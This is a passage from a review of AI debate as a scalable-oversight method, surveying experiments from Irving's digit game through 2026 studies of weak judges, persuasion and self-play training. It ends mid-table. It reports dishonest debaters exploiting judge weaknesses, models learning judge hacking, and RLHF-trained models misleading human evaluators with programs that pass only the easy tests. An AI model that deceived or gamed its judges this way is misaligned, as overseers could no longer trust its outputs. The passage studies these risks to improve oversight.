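The lies that succeeded despite commitment were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were more scattered, so the debaters had found a specific weakness. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused it. Debaters could only reveal nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

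### The cat-or-dog game

The next game used human debaters and ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them has to lie about which animal it shows. They can say anything and draw rectangles to point to parts of the photograph, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel per debate, and the revealed pixels are the only information the judge can be sure of.

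Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice truthfully says that a photograph shows a cat and the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob says the photograph shows a dog playing in grass, and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the facts around it, and the argument narrows until the debaters disagree about a single pixel. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins. She rarely needs to reveal her pixel earlier, because if she states a colour and Bob doesn't use his own pixel to contradict her, the judge can assume she is right.

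Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, and that the honest player usually won. But they had only played informally and left a proper experiment to future work.

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), doubted that the result would carry over to AI debaters. For example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest player would describe the photograph, while a human liar would struggle to invent details that quickly, but an AI liar might not.

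### The case for testing debate on people

Irving and Askell argued that researchers should not wait for AI systems that could debate in ordinary language. People could play the debaters instead, in a pure social science experiment that would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

Irving and Askell suspected that whether debate helps biased judges depends on a threshold. Debate could improve the verdicts of a judge who gives up biases when a debater points them out, but it would worsen the verdicts of a judge who accepts anything that confirms a bias, because that judge would reward debaters for exploiting it. They called this threshold an intuition and said that nobody knew which side of it people were on. They hoped to find or train unusually good judges, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research had identified amateurs who forecast world events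 better than many professionals.

A useful task has to meet several conditions that are hard to satisfy together. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must find the false one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check some facts. The debaters must also lie well. Subject experts may have little practice at this, and if they lie badly, the honest debater will win for a reason that would not apply to a trained AI system. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which a method appears to work in an experiment when it does not.

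Irving and Askell had tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with a non-expert as judge. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve a well-known class of logic problems, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The judge identified the honest debater, and so did several people who read the transcript afterwards. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

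### Debating physics problems

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate on people more systematically. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates on short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The problems need little mathematics but confuse most people.

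The debaters were people who knew some physics and had thought about the problems. The early judges knew little physics and were hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Beth Barnes, who worked on the project, told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they did. The team played the game, looked for dishonest strategies that worked, and changed the rules to stop them. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

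At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The Mechanical Turk workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. Liars ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The liar asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Liars also gained an advantage by speaking first and setting up the problem misleadingly. Every individual claim after that could be true and still lead to the wrong answer.

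Barnes and colleagues responded with a much stricter format:

1. Both debaters submit an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and fits into 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the objections to its own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the liar choose which one, to make the test harder.
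5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

This format made evasion harder but helped liars who used ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water does not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The honest debater had to explain this in very little space to a judge who did not know physics, and often failed.

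The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot tell which meaning would now be convenient. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim about sinking, because the air has escaped. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination thus imposes the kind of commitment that made a large difference in the digit game.

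Developers can save copies of an AI system but not of a person, so cross-examination with human debaters needed a substitute. One version let a debater who received an unexpected reply rewind the debate to the earlier round, and the opponent then had to commit to one meaning. This relies on good faith, since a losing player could keep rewinding. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but this is the designers' own impression, which is much weaker evidence than a measured rate of correct verdicts.

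Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes further rule changes made by December 2020. Some dishonest debaters had made only true claims that added up to a false impression, so a new rule let the honest debater challenge the overall impression as well as the separate claims. Others had stalled by returning to the same question, so debaters now had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

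Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that it depended on how much probability debaters had given to what turned out to be correct. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose number was closer to the outcome won, the liar would win 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule of the kind they adopted, the liar would gain about 0.02 points on the honest debater in each of 98 cases out of 100 and lose about 5.3 points in each of the other two, which is a loss on average. The rule discourages false confidence, but nobody can calculate the score until someone has established whether the claim is true.

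The rules still provided no way to counter obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics problem they had studied.

### True evidence and known answers

In all these games, the judge can fully trust some of the evidence. The pixels are real, the Wikipedia sentence is quoted accurately, and the replies in cross-examination are what the opponent said. The experimenters also know, or have agreed on, which side is right before the debate begins. Michael and colleagues later kept both features in their reading-comprehension debates.

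The irrigation plan has neither feature. In the cat-or-dog game, the liar loses because the disagreement eventually narrows to one pixel that someone can reveal. A dispute about the coastal wells would narrow to an inference about the tenth year, and the debaters could reveal nothing that settles it. One debater's silence would also be weaker evidence that the other's claim is true, because Bob can immediately refute a false statement about a pixel but may have no way to refute a false forecast.

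The physics team also avoided another kind of question that resembles a forecast, in which the evidence supports an answer but the debaters can't explain why it is right. A question about slinkies, the spring toys, caused trouble because videos clearly showed what happens but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can say only that the evidence favors one answer. Barnes similarly told Filan that if an AI debater relies on a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data, the judge would have to go through the data to check it. Someone who has watched many coastal wells fail may likewise know that these wells will fail too, without being able to explain why.

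Irving and Askell recognised that the questions they wanted debate for have no known correct answers. One experiment they proposed partly avoids this problem by holding debates about whether to call back a job applicant, with the name on the résumé varied at random. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Experimenters could likewise check whether verdicts on an irrigation plan change with the name of the company proposing it. This would reveal a bias, but a judge could pass the test and still overlook the plan's seawater problem.

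Researchers could also judge debates against what the debaters themselves believe. The quantum computing question had no proven answer, but both debaters held the same view of it, and one argued against that view. Debates about ten-year consequences could work the same way. This would suit Barnes and Christiano's goal, because they wanted an AI system to disclose the consequences it expects, including harms, when it recommends a plan. Such an experiment would measure whether judges can recognise an honest forecast, but not whether the forecast was correct.

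## Experiments on whether debate makes judges more accurate

OpenAI used its physics debates to improve the rules of debate but did not measure how often judges reached the correct verdict. Since 2022, several research groups have measured this by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often they are right after a debate, after a consultancy, or without help.

### Hiding a story from the judge

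Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two early experiments in 2022. They used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, and people wrote the arguments for each answer. Debate did not make judges more accurate, whether it had one turn (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*) or two.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a positive result from the same collection, with longer debates and more skilled debaters. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn of up to 750 characters, a debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of the hidden story, and the software highlighted genuine quotes so that the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate.

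The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives both answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. In the consultancies, they would have scored better on average by giving both answers 50% and stopping immediately, because confident mistakes lower the score heavily.

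The accuracy figures of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy come from 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The difference has a *p*-value of 0.04, so if the two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, especially because the team added consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed during that work. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

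When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was a poor liar. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This experiment shows why Irving and Askell worried about tests with unskilled liars, since a judge who can spot a clumsy liar doesn't need an opponent to expose it.

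Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models made judges more accurate on the same kind of question. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a tool checked each quotation against the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The human results come from 953 judgments in the final test phase. The researchers selected the human judges by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, to avoid using the answer key to choose them.

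Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were as accurate as those who only read the finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The judges' confidence was informative. In debates without questions, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

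### Measuring the truth advantage

Khan and colleagues also measured something close to the truth advantage. They built 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one a judge would probably find most convincing. This didn't require knowing which answer was right. The debaters then competed in a tournament, and the researchers rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A debater with a 100-point lead over its opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

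Each debater received one rating for defending the right answer and another for defending the wrong one. Debaters were rated higher when they defended the right answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were persuasive than when both were weak. Judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, who had improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

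This is encouraging for debate because developers expect future systems to be more skilled. But the result depends on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge without the text could not find out. A debater describing the tenth year of pumping could invent facts in the same way. Developers had also trained the models to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at lying.

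### Letting the judge see the whole problem

When the judge can't read the text, debate may succeed partly because it gives the judge more evidence. Two debaters who each quote passages supporting their own side show the judge more of the story than one consultant does, which would help even if the judge were no better at evaluating arguments. To separate the two effects, researchers have shown the whole problem to a judge who is less skilled than the debaters.

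Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and reasoning about images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debate's gains over consultancy in these experiments as smaller than those in the hidden-text experiments. Carro and colleagues report that debate barely improved on an unaided judge, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that AI judges might have had little training for the task, since developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

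In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate does help. One model proposed a solution, an equally strong critic was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model then gave the verdict. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must produce exactly the right grid of coloured squares.

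Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because it never catches an incorrect solution. The table shows how often each model solves the problems alone, and how much debate changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

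| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

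Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt, but it remained statistically significant. The debater's lead over the judge in solving problems does not explain which pairs benefited. Debate helped a lot in the first row, where the lead was only 8.5 points, but had no effect in the second, where it was 13.2 points.

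Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor of success was the difference between the critic's and the judge's ability to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at this than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had little to add.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. For example, if a critic says a computer program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input. Judges did such checks in the successful pairs, but in the unsuccessful pairs they checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as an opinion to summarise.

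Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the successful pairs, debate lowered judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Wrongful approval is the right error to reduce for delayed harms, because the irrigation plan causes damage if an official approves it.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening message, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. Asking an independent critic for one assessment would have taken less effort and worked about as well. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training, where a critic might learn to exaggerate if nobody could answer it.

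They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that other differences between the puzzles and the programming problems could also explain the results. A computer can verify the answers to both kinds of task. A critic who understands aquifers better than the district's official would have the required advantage in knowledge, but the official could not work through a test input to see whether the wells will fail. The official might then have to treat the critic as a witness, as the judges in the unsuccessful pairs did.

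### Letting the advisers change their answers

Most debates forbid a debater to change sides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that this rule asks too much of a weak judge, who has to choose between two sophisticated arguments. In their alternative, called Disagreement Resolution, two models try to settle the question between themselves:

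1. Each model gives its own answer and its reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and decides.

The researchers tested this on expert-level questions in science and other academic subjects. They kept the 620 cases in which two models gave different answers and one of them was right. They compared it with a debate in which both models had to defend their first answers, and with two consultants who wrote without seeing each other's arguments.

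| Who decides, and with what help | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge with two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

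Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall. Debate was about as accurate as picking at random between the two models' answers, and less accurate than reading two separate opinions. But under either method, someone who knew which model was usually more accurate could have always taken its answer and been right slightly more often than the judge (last row). Only the second pair of models was more accurate with discussion than its stronger member was alone.

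The judge also had little influence. When the models agreed, which they nearly always did, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 recorded cases. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often the two models agreed on the correct answer. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate came out ahead by about 3 points.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. For example, if both models believe that the irrigation plan is safe, Disagreement Resolution ends the discussion and the judge approves the plan. In principle, debate guards against this by giving one side a reason to keep objecting.

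### People judging unfamiliar claims

People who judge a real plan usually have opinions about it beforehand, unlike the judges in the story experiments. Salman Rahman and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using contested claims about COVID-19 and the climate. They divided human judges, and AI judges instructed to hold particular views, into those with mainstream and those with sceptical beliefs. Carro and colleagues list the study among those in which debate outperformed consultancy. They also report that AI judges with assigned human personas were more accurate than either people or AI judges without personas.

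For their own experiment, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would hold weaker beliefs. The ten topics included mirror life, quantum computers, the 3D printing of organs, and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and decided that such flights were not viable. The first is true, but someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the second more plausible.

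Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. No text was hidden from the judge. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy, so that one discussion could not influence the verdict on another. Across all conditions, the study kept responses from 507 people, some of whom took part in group discussions.

In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people chose the true statement before the debate and 53 did so afterwards, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If debate had no effect, switches in either direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers ran many tests, which makes a chance result more likely, and after they corrected for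 this the *p*-value was 0.028.

In the consultancy condition, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand and 39 were right afterwards, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate condition. A single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate, which would be a problem if they were approving a plan.

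The result is less certain than it looks from the two headline figures. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so the comparison depends on how much each group's accuracy changed. The final scores, 53 of 92 and 39 of 80, are not significantly different on a standard test. People who started with a false general belief reached only 44.4% accuracy after debate, up from 20.0%. The authors wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. The questions need specialised knowledge but little reasoning, so they are more like "has seawater reached wells like these before?" than "what will ten years of pumping do to these wells?"

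### Does the lesson carry over to a related question?

Correcting a mistaken belief would be more valuable if it also helped people answer related questions. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. For supersonic airliners, they might read a debate on American policy and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it.

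Carro and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the benefit of debate appears to transfer. They compared the 58.4% (52 right answers out of 89) with the 50% expected from guessing and reported *p* = 1.0. That value is corrected for multiple tests and capped at 1. Without the correction, the *p*-value would be about 0.14. The result slightly favours transfer, but guessing could easily have produced it.

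Their other argument is that people did about equally well on the related question and on the question they had just seen debated, with a difference of less than one percentage point. But the uncertainty around that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and the benefit of debate in the main condition was only 16 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no transfer to full transfer. A larger experiment could settle this. Until then, there is no good reason to think that an official who has seen a debate about salt in the wells will be better at noticing a related danger in the next plan.

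### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
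| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, started with a fair amount of knowledge, but its accuracy fell to chance. Most of these judges already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from debate and many right answers they could be talked out of. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not too much. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The human judges, who improved, were probably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges.

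In another set of trials, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it had the true belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and less accurate when it had the false one, from 13.1% to 8.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to give it up if the debate provided good enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

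Discussion made some panels of AI judges less accurate. In three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones when all the judges are copies of one model, but the evidence for this is weak. Lone judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence (*p* = 0.22). Pressure to agree with the majority, whether it was right or wrong, explains much of the change in the judges' positions.

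The clearest gains in this study came with human judges, and an automatic judge might not improve as much. This matters because a training run may need many thousands of debates, and developers can't afford a human judge for each one.

### AI systems that out-persuade expert humans

All of these experiments used debaters of limited persuasive skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems have become. In its first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

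The elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

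The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the elite debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

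People could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

The experiment did not test whether truth has an advantage in debate, because each person talked to only one persuader and nobody was there to object to false claims. The policy questions also had no correct answers. The set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate, and the result supports Khan and colleagues' finding that a persuasive consultant can mislead a judge who hears nobody else.

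### Why persuasive skill does not show that truth wins

When two copies of the same system debate, the liar is as skilled at persuasion as the honest debater, so an honest debater's persuasiveness is no reason to take these results as good news for debate either. Suppose each copy has a rating of *s* for general skill, and the honest one gets a bonus of *b* because the facts are on its side. The honest debater's lead is (*s* + *b*) − *s* = *b*, so making both debaters more skilled changes its chance of winning only if it also changes *b*. With *b* = 100 on the Elo scale, the honest debater wins about 64% of the time at any skill level.

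Khan and colleagues found that *b*, the bonus for arguing the true side, was positive and grew with skill when debaters could quote a real text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy had close to zero value when nobody could reply. These results suggest that truth gains an advantage when an opponent uses evidence the judge accepts to show what is wrong with a false claim. People do not seem to reward truth just from reading it.

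A dishonest debater could make more false claims than an honest opponent has room to refute, since a claim stated in ten words may take fifty to refute. The debate experiments avoided this by limiting each turn to 100 or 150 words, and these limits may have improved accuracy more than their designers intended. Formats that follow a single line of argument offer similar protection, because the honest debater only has to refute the claim that decides the debate.

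*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study of subjective questions, offers further but doubtful support for the truth advantage. It measured what AI models believed, had them argue for and against those beliefs, and found them more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. It concludes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no correct answers, so the result concerns sincerity rather than truth. By the same reasoning, a model that sincerely but wrongly believes the wells are safe would be most persuasive when reassuring the district.

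*b* may be small for a harm ten years away, even if it is large for stories. The liar can accept every present fact and dispute only what those facts imply about the tenth year. A judge who cannot tell true claims from false ones by reading them can then judge only by the quality of the writing, which is the same on both sides.

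## Experiments that train debaters to win

Most of the experiments described so far used debaters that were already trained, so the judge's verdicts did not change them. But Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. A judge who does well with already trained debaters can do much worse during training, because training rewards debaters for finding and exploiting the judge's mistakes.

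Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 39% wrongly in ordinary ways. The other 1% of its answers are wrong but include the phrase "as the official survey confirms", which the judge always believes. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the ordinary wrong ones. In a test of the finished model, the judge is right about 85% of the time, and the phrase hardly affects the result. In training, however, a wrong answer earns 1 point with the phrase and an average of 0.2 without it, while a correct answer without the phrase averages 0.9. The model therefore learns to use the phrase in every answer, and the judge approves them all.

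This is judge hacking, which the formal analysis of judge errors predicts and training experiments have now produced. In a debate, an opponent could point out that there was no survey. But the opponent also learns from the judge's verdicts, and may discover its own phrases that sway the judge.

### Training without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects people who judge without help. They trained one model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged each model's work from before and after the training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had the text and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

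| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

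The share of correct answers barely increased. The model's programs are the clearest evidence of what it had learned. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests even more. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by hand could be fooled in the same way.

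Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. Since neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, the main way left to earn more reward was to sound convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

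Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy now rose with reward, from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it did not fall as reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

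Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is more informative about what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the facts needed to settle the question. In a reading test, that is a bug, because the developers could have supplied the story, but nobody judging the irrigation plan in advance can be given the results of its tenth year.

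### Self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first training run to show that debate practice can make judges more accurate. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had found no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues hid QuALITY stories from the judge and assigned each debater one of two answers. The debater was Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

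At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played the debate to its end from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. They then adjusted the debater to make the more successful speech more likely, adjusting it more when the two outcomes differed more. This training didn't require knowing which answer was right. The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version trained only to imitate debate transcripts.

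Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the imitators. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more convincing but left the judge no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The researchers also showed the speeches to a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in the training. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

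Refuting the opponent contributed little to these results. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% after debate. Seven of the nine percentage points that debate added therefore came from reading both sides. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, also worked as well as two-turn debates. This gives little support to truth advantage, which is about refuting lies.

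One debater in every pair also had to defend the wrong answer. The experiment could show that training made the debates more useful to a judge, but not that it made a model more likely to give correct answers on its own, which is the result developers need to use debate for training.

### A solver, a critic and a judge that does not change

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in their 2026 study of mathematics. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solves about 67% of the problems when it tries them itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Each debate has five steps:

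1. The solver reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
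4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.
5. The training algorithm uses both rewards to adjust the shared model. The judge stays the same throughout.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. They also trained one with rewards from the answer key, which shows roughly how well a solver could do if the judge never made a mistake. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on problems not used in training.

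| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
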